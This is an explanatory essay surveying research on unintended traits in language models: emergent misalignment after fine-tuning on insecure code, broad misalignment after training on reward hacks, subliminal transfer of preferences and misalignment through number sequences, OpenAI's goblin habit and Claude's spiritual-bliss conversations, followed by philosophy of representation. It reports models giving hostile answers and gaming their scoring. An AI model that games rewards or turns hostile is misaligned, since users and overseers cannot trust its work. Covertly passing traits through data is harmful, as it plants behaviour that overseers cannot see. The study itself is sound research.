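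The test for misalignment used eight open questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and coherent answers that scored below 30 counted as misaligned. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after fine-tuning and never before it. The rate after fine-tuning was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for the small GPT-4o-mini.

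These rates apply to questions the researchers selected, so they don't predict how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also cites evidence that the measured rate shifts substantially when researchers re-score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. These problems matter less when comparing models on the same questions with the same judge.

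For comparison, Betley and colleagues trained one set of models on secure code, another to comply with harmful requests, and a third on the same insecure code as before, but with the user asking for vulnerabilities, for instance to use in teaching. None showed similar misalignment. The third set is the most informative because its training answers were identical to the originals, so the code alone can't explain the hostility. In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the researchers suggest that models infer a malicious intention behind the training data and carry it over to other situations.

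Other kinds of data can have the same effect as insecure code. Betley and colleagues cite later experiments in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. The effect doesn't require safety training either. They found it in a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had only been through pretraining, though they had to embed the questions in the code of a web application to get usable answers. That format makes misalignment harder to measure separately from insecure coding, since a script that pops up the message "join my cult" is both insecure code and a misaligned answer.

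### Why a narrow task changes so much

One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a persona the model already had. A model that has learned to predict many kinds of writer may have features for hostile ones, and a hostile writer is more likely to hide a vulnerability in someone's code. *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025), as described by Betley and colleagues, used sparse autoencoders to look for such features. Training on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on unrelated questions. Other researchers have raised or lowered misalignment by adding "persona vectors" to the model's activations or subtracting them.

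This explanation fits the teaching experiment well. An obliging assistant would write vulnerable code for a user who asked for it, so predicting those answers doesn't require a hostile persona. The interventions show that the persona features affect the hostile answers, but not why training strengthened those features.

A second explanation is that a broad change is easier for gradient descent to find, or more stable, than a narrow one. A toy model illustrates the idea. Suppose the log-odds of insecure code on a coding request increase by

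z = kb + n

where b strengthens a hostile persona on every prompt and n acts only on coding requests. The loss depends on z alone, so b or n could do the whole job. But the gradient for b is k times as large as the gradient for n. If both start at zero, b stays k times as large as n, and its contribution to z is k² times as large. With k = 3, the persona does 90% of the work. The training data contain no unrelated questions on which hostility would raise the loss, so nothing pushes b back down.

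In this model, the two explanations work together, because k is large only if pretraining has already built a persona that strongly affects code. The model would also explain why Wang and others found that misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the training examples were insecure code. Training on harmless examples discourages the language model from being hostile everywhere.

The experimental evidence for this second explanation is suggestive. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a popular summary of one study, reports that the general solution had a lower loss than the narrow one and was more robust when researchers perturbed it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer training towards a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that was better aligned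 on other questions at a similar or lower training loss, though their schedules could have missed a narrow solution. They could also use a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards, so the spread depends partly on structure that was already there.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, from November 2026, still describes the cause as contested.

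### Learning to cheat

A 2025 study by Taylor and others, *School of reward hacks*, trained models to exploit flaws in how their work was scored, on tasks that were otherwise harmless. Betley and colleagues report that these models also became broadly misaligned. This makes it less likely that models trained on insecure code become misaligned only because they generalise from the harm in that code to other kinds of harm.

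Cheating on a harmless task and hiding a vulnerability in code have little in common except that both go against what the user evidently wanted. This fits the idea that models generalise from an apparent intention. The result also matters more in practice than the original one, because few developers would train a chatbot to write insecure code, but reinforcement learning can reward cheating by accident. Training would then be rewarding the cheating but not any hostility that came with it.

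### Preferences that pass through numbers

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences generated by a copy of the model that they had told to be evil. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, mainly to questions formatted like the training data. But the sequences often contained numbers with sinister associations, such as 666 and 911, which may have revealed the evil intent.

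In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found that a trait can pass from one model to another through numbers with no such associations. They call this subliminal learning and first reported it in 2025. In the main experiment, they instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and punctuation, and kept 10,000 of the rest. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano to imitate these answers without the instruction about owls. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Nine other animals and trees gave similar results, but numbers from a model given no such instruction did not have this effect.

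Misalignment passed to students in the same way. The teacher was a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on insecure code, and the researchers also removed 34 numbers with bad associations from its lists. Its student gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, while students of well-behaved teachers did so less than 1% of the time. A student trained instead on the teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

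Students generally acquired the preference for owls only from a teacher built on the same base model. The one exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which could teach each other and which, according to an OpenAI developer, have the same starting weights. Showing a model the numbers in its prompt, without any training, had no effect. These results suggest that the numbers did not contain a hidden reference to owls that the filter missed, since other capable models should have picked it up.

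### Why imitation pulls the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain the role of the shared base model. Let θ₀ be the weights from which both networks start. The teacher takes one small step to reduce some loss L, which might be low for answers that praise owls:

θ_T = θ₀ + εd, where d = −∇L(θ₀)

Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs on input x with respect to its weights, at θ₀. When ε is small, the teacher's step changes its outputs by about εJ(x)d. The student starts at θ₀ and takes one gradient step of size α to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Averaged over the training inputs, this step is

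Δ ≈ αε E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)] d

To first order, moving the weights by Δ changes the teacher's loss by ∇L·Δ, which equals −d·Δ. Therefore

change in L ≈ −αε E‖J(x)d‖²

A squared length is never negative, so to first order the student's step can't raise the teacher's loss, whatever the inputs are. The loss stays the same to first order only if J(x)d is zero on every training input, which means the teacher's step didn't affect any of the outputs the student copies.

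Suppose a network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the teacher moves along d = (1, 2). If the student trains only on the input (1, 1), then J(x)d = 3 and the teacher's loss falls by about 9αε. If it trains only on (2, −1), then J(x)d = 0 and the student learns nothing, though almost any other input would transmit something.

The derivation depends on the shared starting weights, which make the two networks' outputs identical before the teacher's step. The student's error then comes entirely from what the teacher learned in that step. If the networks start from different weights, the error also includes the original difference between them, which doesn't shrink with ε and therefore dominates the student's step. Cloud and colleagues prove the same result for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use.

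They also demonstrated the effect in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, which had ten outputs for the digits and 50 extra ones with no meaning. The teacher trained only on the digits. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It learned to recognise digits with high accuracy without training on any digits or labels. Its connections to the ten digit outputs were still the random ones it had started with, so this is an unusually clear case of a property depending on the starting weights.

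The theorem covers one small training step on the teacher's full outputs, whereas the language-model experiments used many steps on sampled and filtered text, as Cloud and colleagues acknowledge. The main owl teacher got its preference from an instruction and had the same weights as the student, so the theorem does not directly apply to it. Cloud and colleagues got similar results with teachers fine-tuned to prefer an animal. But the theorem gives only the direction of the student's movement, so it can't predict the size of the rise from 12% to 60%.

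### What carries the trait

Much of the research in 2026 has tried to identify what in the numbers carries the trait. Schrodi and others traced it to "divergence tokens", the rare positions at which teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. For example, a teacher that prefers owls might continue a list with 574 where one that prefers cats would write 547, though the two would agree nearly everywhere else. According to the summary of this result in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), excluding these positions from the student's loss mostly removes the transfer. *Imprinting* (2026) found that about 2% of positions were divergence tokens in a related experiment with two teachers, one that avoids harm and one that accepts it.

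This shows where the signal is, but not why a love of owls would affect a choice between two numbers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, consider two explanations. A cat-loving teacher might write more nines because cats have nine lives, or the link between preference and number might be an accident of the weights. They favour the second explanation and suggest that the teacher acts much like a random network, which turns each preference into an arbitrary shift in the numbers it writes. A student with the same weights has the same accidental links, so it can learn the preference from the shift.

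To test this, they added random noise to the model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times stronger in Llama 3.1 8B, though noise should have weakened it if meaningful associations carried the trait. They tried only one version of this test and acknowledge that it doesn't prove noise drives the effect in unaltered models.

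The mapping from a teacher's preferences to its numbers is not simply random. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that teachers with related preferences tended to shift their numbers in similar ways. This would not be expected if the teachers acted like random networks. A teacher that preferred emerald could also raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75% of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and transfer was stronger between related traits in all 30 experimental settings. Accidental links could still be involved, since instructions about emerald and green probably produce similar activations to begin with.

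Results from some models also count against the idea that rare tokens carry the trait. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced every number in the lists with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher used each number, so the new numbers didn't depend on the prompt or the surrounding numbers. In small Pythia models, the new lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer, so overall frequencies carried much of the signal. In OLMo models, they produced only 5–36%. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. The signal therefore seems to take different forms in different models.

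Findings also conflict over what the student learns. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that an instruction to love owls acts much like adding a single vector to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along that direction removed over half of the acquired behaviour, and traits whose vectors couldn't change the original model's preferences didn't transfer. But when Hadley and Gultepe trained a single vector on numbers from an instructed teacher, it didn't reliably transmit the preference, although full students of the same teacher acquired it. A difference between models may not be enough to explain the conflict. Blank and colleagues ran their main experiments on other models, but they also tested Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two that Hadley and Gultepe used. There too,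 the traits whose vectors most changed the original model's preferences tended to transfer best.

### How fragile the effect is

An independent study, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), confirmed the general finding in Qwen2.5-7B. But the effect depends heavily on training details. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied how it depends on LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix. The add-on's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change the matrix. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

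It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. These are the percentages of answers that named a wolf after training at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher:

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's default | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt | Tested with an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT prompt | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
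| Empty | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

A student model that names wolves in half its answers under one prompt can seem almost normal under another. When Nief and colleagues switched off the add-on only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt, most of the effect disappeared. They also found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, although Hadley and Gultepe's students based on that model named some animals in almost 100% of their answers.

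Tang and colleagues disagree that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. They obtained transfer in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters while training all its weights, using plain gradient descent. They also found some transfer between models with different starting weights. For each combination of Pythia models, they counted the students whose probability of naming the target animal was higher than that of every comparison student:

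| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect doesn't require the teacher and student to share a starting point, but sharing one made it much larger in these models. It mattered less in OLMo, where the median increase was between 2 and 4 points whenever the teacher and student were different models.

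A student may also acquire a topic from its teacher without the teacher's attitude towards it. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that loved cats and teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-lovers named cats 42% of the time and students of the cat-haters 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. Students did seem to acquire the teacher's attitude towards the colour crimson, which they named as their favourite 65% of the time if their teacher loved it and only 3% if their teacher hated it.

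### Whether training selected these traits

Subliminal learning looks like a perfect example of an unselected trait, because the training data never mention owls. But the student's loss rewards it for matching the teacher's numbers, and the teacher's preference affects those numbers. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, give a simple way to express this. For a list of numbers r, let

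G(r) = log p(r | owl instruction) − log p(r | neutral instruction)

The average of G over the lists that an owl-loving teacher writes equals the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is positive if the instruction changes the numbers at all. A student that behaved as if it had received the owl instruction would therefore have a lower loss on these lists. Blank and colleagues observed this directly in some models, where adding a trait's vector to a model's activations improved its predictions of numbers that the same model had generated with that trait.

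The internal shift towards the teacher is therefore best classed as instrumentally selected. The student's answers about animals are a by-product, because the loss never scores them and they change only as a result of that shift. In principle, the student could have matched the numbers without changing these answers. This partly happened in Nief and colleagues' experiments, where the students mostly showed the preference only under the system prompt they had seen in training.

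Liu and colleagues tested how much the number task depends on the shift by penalising movement along the trait's direction during training. In one experiment with a misaligned teacher, this cut the student's misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, and the student still continued the sequences almost as accurately. The shift may still have lowered the imitation loss, because a student can write acceptable sequences without matching the teacher's exact probabilities.

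Traits can also spread without imitation. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student wrote its own answers and a judge model with a hidden trait scored them. The student acquired the judge's trait in 17 of 48 settings, including six in which the answers contained only numbers. If the judge slightly prefers answers that a model with its own trait would write, the reward selects for the trait even though nobody intended it.

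A similar distinction applies to emergent misalignment. If strengthening a hostile persona makes insecure code more probable, as the persona explanation implies, then training selects for it instrumentally. Liu and colleagues describe BLOCK-EM, which tries to prevent emergent misalignment by constraining the features responsible. It suppressed misalignment in short training runs, but the misalignment returned with longer training, possibly through other pathways. One would expect this if the broad change keeps helping the model predict the code, though longer training could also have weakened the constraint's effect for other reasons.

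The hostile answers to unrelated questions are a by-product in either case, because training on the coding data neither rewards nor penalises them. If the training data also included ordinary conversations, hostile answers would raise the loss, and training would select against them.

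## Unplanned habits in deployed chatbots

In the fine-tuning experiments, the researchers knew exactly what they had trained each model on. With a commercial chatbot, people usually notice a strange habit first and then look for its cause, and only the developer has most of the records they would need. OpenAI published an investigation of this kind in April 2026, after its models started talking about goblins.

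### The reward behind the goblins

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first clearly saw ChatGPT's habit of using the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the two words a few times and asked staff to include them in the check. Staff found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The overall level didn't look alarming, and the cause remained unknown for several months.

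The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. This time, OpenAI found that it was especially common among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which explains some of the goblins. But goblins seemed to become more common with each release, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had given to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins,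 though this figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. The comparison doesn't quite prove this, because the answers with goblins may have been livelier in other ways. A stricter test would replace only the creature in each answer and score the answer again. But if OpenAI is right, the habit was instrumentally selected under the Nerdy prompt, because mentioning goblins reliably earned a high score on a reward meant to measure playfulness.

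### How the habit spread

This doesn't explain the third of goblin mentions that came from responses without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, even though the reward applied only with the prompt.

We would expect equal proportional increases if training changed the word's log-odds by the same amount on every prompt. Adding log 3, about 1.1, to the log-odds of a rare word roughly triples its probability. If the word appeared in 100 of every 100,000 answers with the prompt and 1 of every 100,000 without it, those counts would rise to about 300 and 3. The absolute increase is far smaller without the prompt, which helps to explain why Nerdy still dominated the count.

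OpenAI says the evidence suggests that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. Its post doesn't report a training run without the suspect reward, so some other change could have raised both rates. Transfer is still the most likely explanation, because traits spread beyond the prompts that researchers trained on in controlled experiments. If the habit did transfer, the goblins in ordinary responses were a by-product of the Nerdy training.

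The unplanned habit of mentioning goblins later became part of a training target. OpenAI reuses some of the answers that models write during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. When it searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce its examples, including the word "goblin" wherever it appears in them.

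It is less clear that reusing a model's answers makes a habit grow. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave small open models traits such as superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained new models on their predecessors' outputs. When every round of supervised training started from the original model, the traits mostly persisted or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials. Small changes in setup could also reverse this growth. In one case, a trait grew when it was created with 24 examples but faded when it was created with 26.

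Preference optimisation did reliably strengthen traits, but only when each round continued from the previous round's weights and kept favouring the model's recent answers. If the same is true of larger models, the reused data may have kept GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins, and continued rewards may have made it mention them more often. OpenAI's account doesn't separate these two influences, and Roe and colleagues studied broad traits rather than the frequent use of particular words.

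### When a habit only seems to have gone

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex not to talk about goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction.

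Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's responses after mid-March. OpenAI attributes the drop to retiring Nerdy, which changed the mix of prompts rather than the model. Someone who saw only ChatGPT's answers could easily have mistaken the drop for an effect of retraining. The Codex instruction also suppresses the words without removing the model's tendency to use them.

Records of real use were still essential, because they revealed a habit that had not caused a failed evaluation or a spike in a training metric. The habit was concentrated in one personality, which suggested that the reward was the cause. But OpenAI counted mentions of goblins only because one researcher happened to suggest it. A less comical habit, such as a slight bias in financial advice, might have gone uncounted for much longer.

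### Claude's drift towards spiritual themes

Nobody has published a comparable explanation for a habit of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes conversations between two copies of the model given minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then moved to profuse gratitude, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity. Many ended in Sanskrit, emojis or blank messages. In a set of 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

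Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a state that conversations tend to reach from different starting points. Later descriptions sometimes exaggerate how common it was. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) applies the 90% figure to the whole progression, but the system card gives it only for the opening talk of consciousness.

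The frequency also depends heavily on the setting. When the copies could end the conversation, they usually ended it after about seven turns, before any spiritual themes developed. In automated safety tests that gave the model specific tasks, including harmful ones, about 13% of conversations reached the bliss state within 50 turns. Similar exchanges seem to have been rare with real users. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations from early testing and found signs of extreme happiness in 1,787. About 70 of those (3.87%) belonged to a cluster about philosophical explorations of consciousness.

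The habit has since changed. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports on 200 conversations between copies of the same model, for each of several models. The bliss ending occurred in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none with models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Opus 4.6's conversations mostly turned into exchanges of single emojis, while 55% of Mythos Preview's ended in a circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end. The card doesn't give a cause for the change.

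In an outside study, *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five 60-message conversations for each of seven models and found the bliss state in four: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one model each from the Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The result for Sonnet 4.5 conflicts with Anthropic's, but the two groups used different prompts and definitions. Anthropic looked for celebratory affirmations and cosmic symbols, and counted plain emoji exchanges separately. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 itself judge the conversations, and they counted both "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression" as bliss. Some conversations could easily qualify under only one of these definitions.

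### Possible explanations for the drift

Anthropic writes in its card that the drift emerged "without intentional training", which rules out only a deliberate cause. OpenAI could truthfully have written the same about goblins in November 2025, before it found the reward that encouraged them.

The most popular explanation, from the blogger Scott Alexander, is that two copies of a model amplify a slight bias in each other. The Anthropic researchers Sam Bowman and Fish largely accept this in the interview *Claude Finds God*. Bowman suggests that fine-tuning taught the models to steer conversations in a warmer, more curious direction, and that repeating this 50 times produces "mantras and spiral emojis". This is at least arithmetically plausible, since a 5% increase in effusiveness with each message would compound to a nearly 19-fold increase over 60 messages. People's replies normally interrupt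 such a process, so raters judging ordinary answers could reward a little warmth without seeing where it leads. The warmth would then be targeted or instrumentally selected, and the spiritual ending would be a by-product.

One of the interviewers objected that a self-reinforcing process should become increasingly manic, whereas these conversations eventually calm into near silence. Kyle Fish agreed that the distinct phases were interesting, and was also surprised that this particular theme dominated so consistently. Amplification explains why a conversation becomes extreme, but not why it settles on this theme.

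Part of the answer may be that copies of a model with no task tend to discuss their own situation. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that models from several families report experiences when prompts keep them focused on their own processing. The paper links this to the talk of consciousness in Claude's conversations. But Claude Mythos Preview also discusses its own experience at length, usually emphasizing uncertainty, and its conversations don't end in bliss, so self-reference alone is not enough to explain that ending.

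*models have some pretty funny attractor states* suggests another explanation for the late stages. A long self-conversation is so unlike the chat training data that it erodes the effects of that training, and the model falls back on the repetitive behaviour of a purely pretrained one. In tests on saved checkpoints of OLMo, the end states from early in fine-tuning resembled the pretrained model's repetition, and they became more coherent as training went on. The author isn't sure that the resemblance reflects a real return to pretrained behaviour. The explanation could account for the loops and the silence, but it does little to explain the choice of theme.

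The habit that appears depends on the model, whatever the mechanism. When Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics, each model's final messages formed their own cluster, and the pattern persisted when the copies had no side to argue. When a commenter left two copies of GPT-4o talking, the copies produced increasingly detailed plans for stakeholder engagement. Three of the seven models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues studied mostly did not enter the bliss state, though the researchers suggest that it reflects the dynamics of dialogue rather than any particular model.

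### What an outsider can't see

Bowman warns that comparisons between Claude models are "so far from being controlled experiments" that they reveal little about the cause, because the models differ in their pretraining data, their fine-tuning and the weight given to each part of it. For the same reason, it is hard to tell why the bliss ending disappeared in the 4.5 generation. Anthropic might have removed a reward, changed the data or trained against the habit directly, and the published conversations would look the same in each case.

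Having a model's weights helps only a little in finding the cause of a habit. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave a questionnaire about the world to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B before and after its post-training. The pretrained version described the world as about as good and safe as people do, while the finished chatbot gave noticeably gloomier answers. The researchers suspect that safety training taught the model to expect harm, but with only two checkpoints they can't tell which part of post-training was responsible. They call for developers to release a checkpoint after every stage and document the data.

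Researchers are also developing methods that trace an output back to the training examples that influenced it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes that existing methods scale poorly to the number of weights in a modern model, and proposes tracing behaviour through the activations instead. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports a method that works for style as well as facts, as tracing a verbal habit would require. But an outsider without the training data can't use these methods. Even with all the training text, an outsider would also have needed the reward scores to explain the goblins.

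For Claude's spiritual drift, four kinds of record would go a long way:

- self-conversations from checkpoints saved throughout training, to find out when the drift began
- reward scores for pairs of answers that differ only in their spiritual language, and for other pairs that differ only in warmth
- counts of spiritual language and of dialogues about AI consciousness in the fine-tuning data, including any text that earlier Claude models wrote
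- repeated training runs with the suspected reward or data removed

If the reward favoured spiritual language itself, the drift would have much the same origin as the goblins. If the reward favoured only warmth, and the drift vanished when Anthropic removed that reward, the drift would be a by-product of rewarding warmth. If the drift persisted after Anthropic removed every suspected reward, researchers would next look at the fine-tuning data and pretraining.

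The training runs need repeating because chance can also determine which habits a model develops. In a small experiment reported in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, using the model's own ratings of its answers as the reward. The rating questions specified no criteria. Some runs produced a blissful persona, and others produced a Party loyalist, hyphenated nonsense or a model that gave itself full marks. If Anthropic retrained a model once without a suspected reward and the drift disappeared, the random seed could be the reason.

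## Whether an unselected internal state can represent anything

Knowing where an internal state came from doesn't settle whether it represents anything. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes an experiment in which Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Meta's Llama 2 models and found directions in activation space that track where cities are. Saying that such a direction represents a city's latitude, as a map does, is a further claim, because it implies that the direction could be wrong about the latitude. A row of pebbles whose spacing happens to match the towns along a coast is not a map of the coast, so moving a pebble doesn't make the row inaccurate.

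According to several influential philosophical theories, an internal state represents something only if selection or learning gave it the function of tracking that thing. By-products and inherited properties would then represent nothing, no matter how accurately a probe could read them.

### Content and the possibility of error

The simple theory that a state represents whatever causes it cannot account for mistakes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. Suppose someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The paper caused the "cat" state, so on this theory the state represents cats or crumpled paper, and the person has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

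The city direction has the same problem. In a story set in Paris, Texas, the word "Paris" might move the direction to its value for the French capital. Whether that is an error depends on whether the direction represents the city in the story or the place people usually mean by the name, and we can't tell which from a correlation.

Correlations are also easy to find. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) criticises the idea that large models develop similar internal structure because they are converging on reality. It cites a 2026 analysis by Gröger and others, which found that many of the reported similarities between models disappeared after correcting for chance matches, which become more common as models grow.

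Teleosemantics tries to solve the disjunction problem by appealing to functions. Selection favoured hearts for pumping blood, so pumping is their function. A diseased heart still has this function, which is why we can say it is failing. Similarly, a state whose function is to track cats misrepresents when paper triggers it.

Supporters of teleosemantics disagree about which part of a state's selection history determines what it represents. Their standard example is the frog, which snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the frog's visual state. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when food was in front of them, so she holds that the state represents food. Karen Neander looks at what selection shaped the visual system to respond to. A frog's eyes can't detect nutrition, so she holds that the state represents something small, dark and moving.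 A frog that snaps at a drifting speck of dirt has made an error on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's.

On Millikan's approach, what the city direction represents depends on what had to be true when later layers used it to lower the loss. Plausibly, its value had to match the city's real location, because this helped the model predict sentences about climates, borders and journeys. On Neander's approach, what it represents depends on what the earlier layers learned to respond to. This may be a pattern in text, since those layers receive only tokens.

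Neander does allow a state to represent a more distant cause. An eye responds to light as a means of responding to the object that reflects it. It is less clear whether a language model responds to tokens as a means of responding to cities. Her theory also concerns perception, so applying it to a language model extends it beyond what it was meant to explain.

If the city direction were a by-product that later layers never used, it would have no function on either approach and would represent nothing. Othello-GPT's reaction to illegal moves also has no function, since it never helped with anything in training.

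However, selection doesn't have to act on each state individually. An octopus can produce a skin pattern that no octopus has produced before, and Millikan holds that the pattern still has the function of camouflage because the mechanism that made it does. Suppose a prompt says that an invented city lies just north of Oslo. The model's state for this city never lowered the loss in training, but it could get a function from the mechanism that learned to locate real cities. So could Othello-GPT's record of a square that doesn't affect the next move, if the circuit that produces the record has the function of tracking squares.

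### A model without a history

The best-known objection to teleosemantics is Donald Davidson's Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. Swampman talks as Davidson would, and his friends can't tell the difference. But he has no history of evolution or learning, so his states have no functions. Teleosemantic theories therefore imply that he has no beliefs, which many people find absurd.

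We can imagine a similar accident with a language model. Suppose a random number generator happened to write a file identical to the weights of Llama 2. The accidental model would answer every question about geography exactly as Llama 2 does, and the same probe would work on it. On teleosemantics, the city direction in Llama 2 may represent latitude while the identical direction in its twin represents nothing. (An ordinary copy of the file raises no such problem, since its contents come from the trained original.)

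Defenders of teleosemantics have tried to weaken the intuition that an unselected state can represent something. Fred Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a replica of his old car, including a needle where the fuel gauge should be. The needle doesn't move with the level of fuel. Dretske thinks it isn't failing to do anything, because nobody designed it to measure anything, though we are tempted to call the gauge broken. Neander adds that in real life such intricate order always results from design or selection, so our habits of judgement mislead us about impossible cases.

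Millikan and Neander also argue that intuitions about Swampman are irrelevant. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but wasn't H₂O would not be water. Similarly, if representation in real creatures turns out to depend on history, Swampman only seems to have it. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson deny that teleosemantics can use this defence. The defence is also less helpful for language models than for Swampman. Chemists could discover what water is because they had agreed samples of it, but the dispute here is about whether language models are examples of representation.

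Nicholas Shea's theory weakens the objection. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but holds that he can acquire it by interacting with the world and learning from feedback. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) lists three processes that can fix functions on Shea's account: natural selection, contributing to a system's own survival, and learning from feedback. A behaviour succeeds when it has the kind of outcome that created or reinforced it in the past.

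Gradient descent is a form of learning from feedback, so Llama 2 doesn't need evolutionary ancestors for its internal states to have functions. Unlike mutations, gradient descent's updates aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference is irrelevant because evolution and gradient descent both create a distinction between normal and abnormal functioning. The accidental twin would not learn from feedback as long as its weights stayed frozen. If a developer fine-tuned it on geography questions and the city direction helped, training would start to preserve the direction for that reason, and the direction could acquire a function. A by-product in an ordinary model could acquire one in the same way.

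### Words, beliefs or cities

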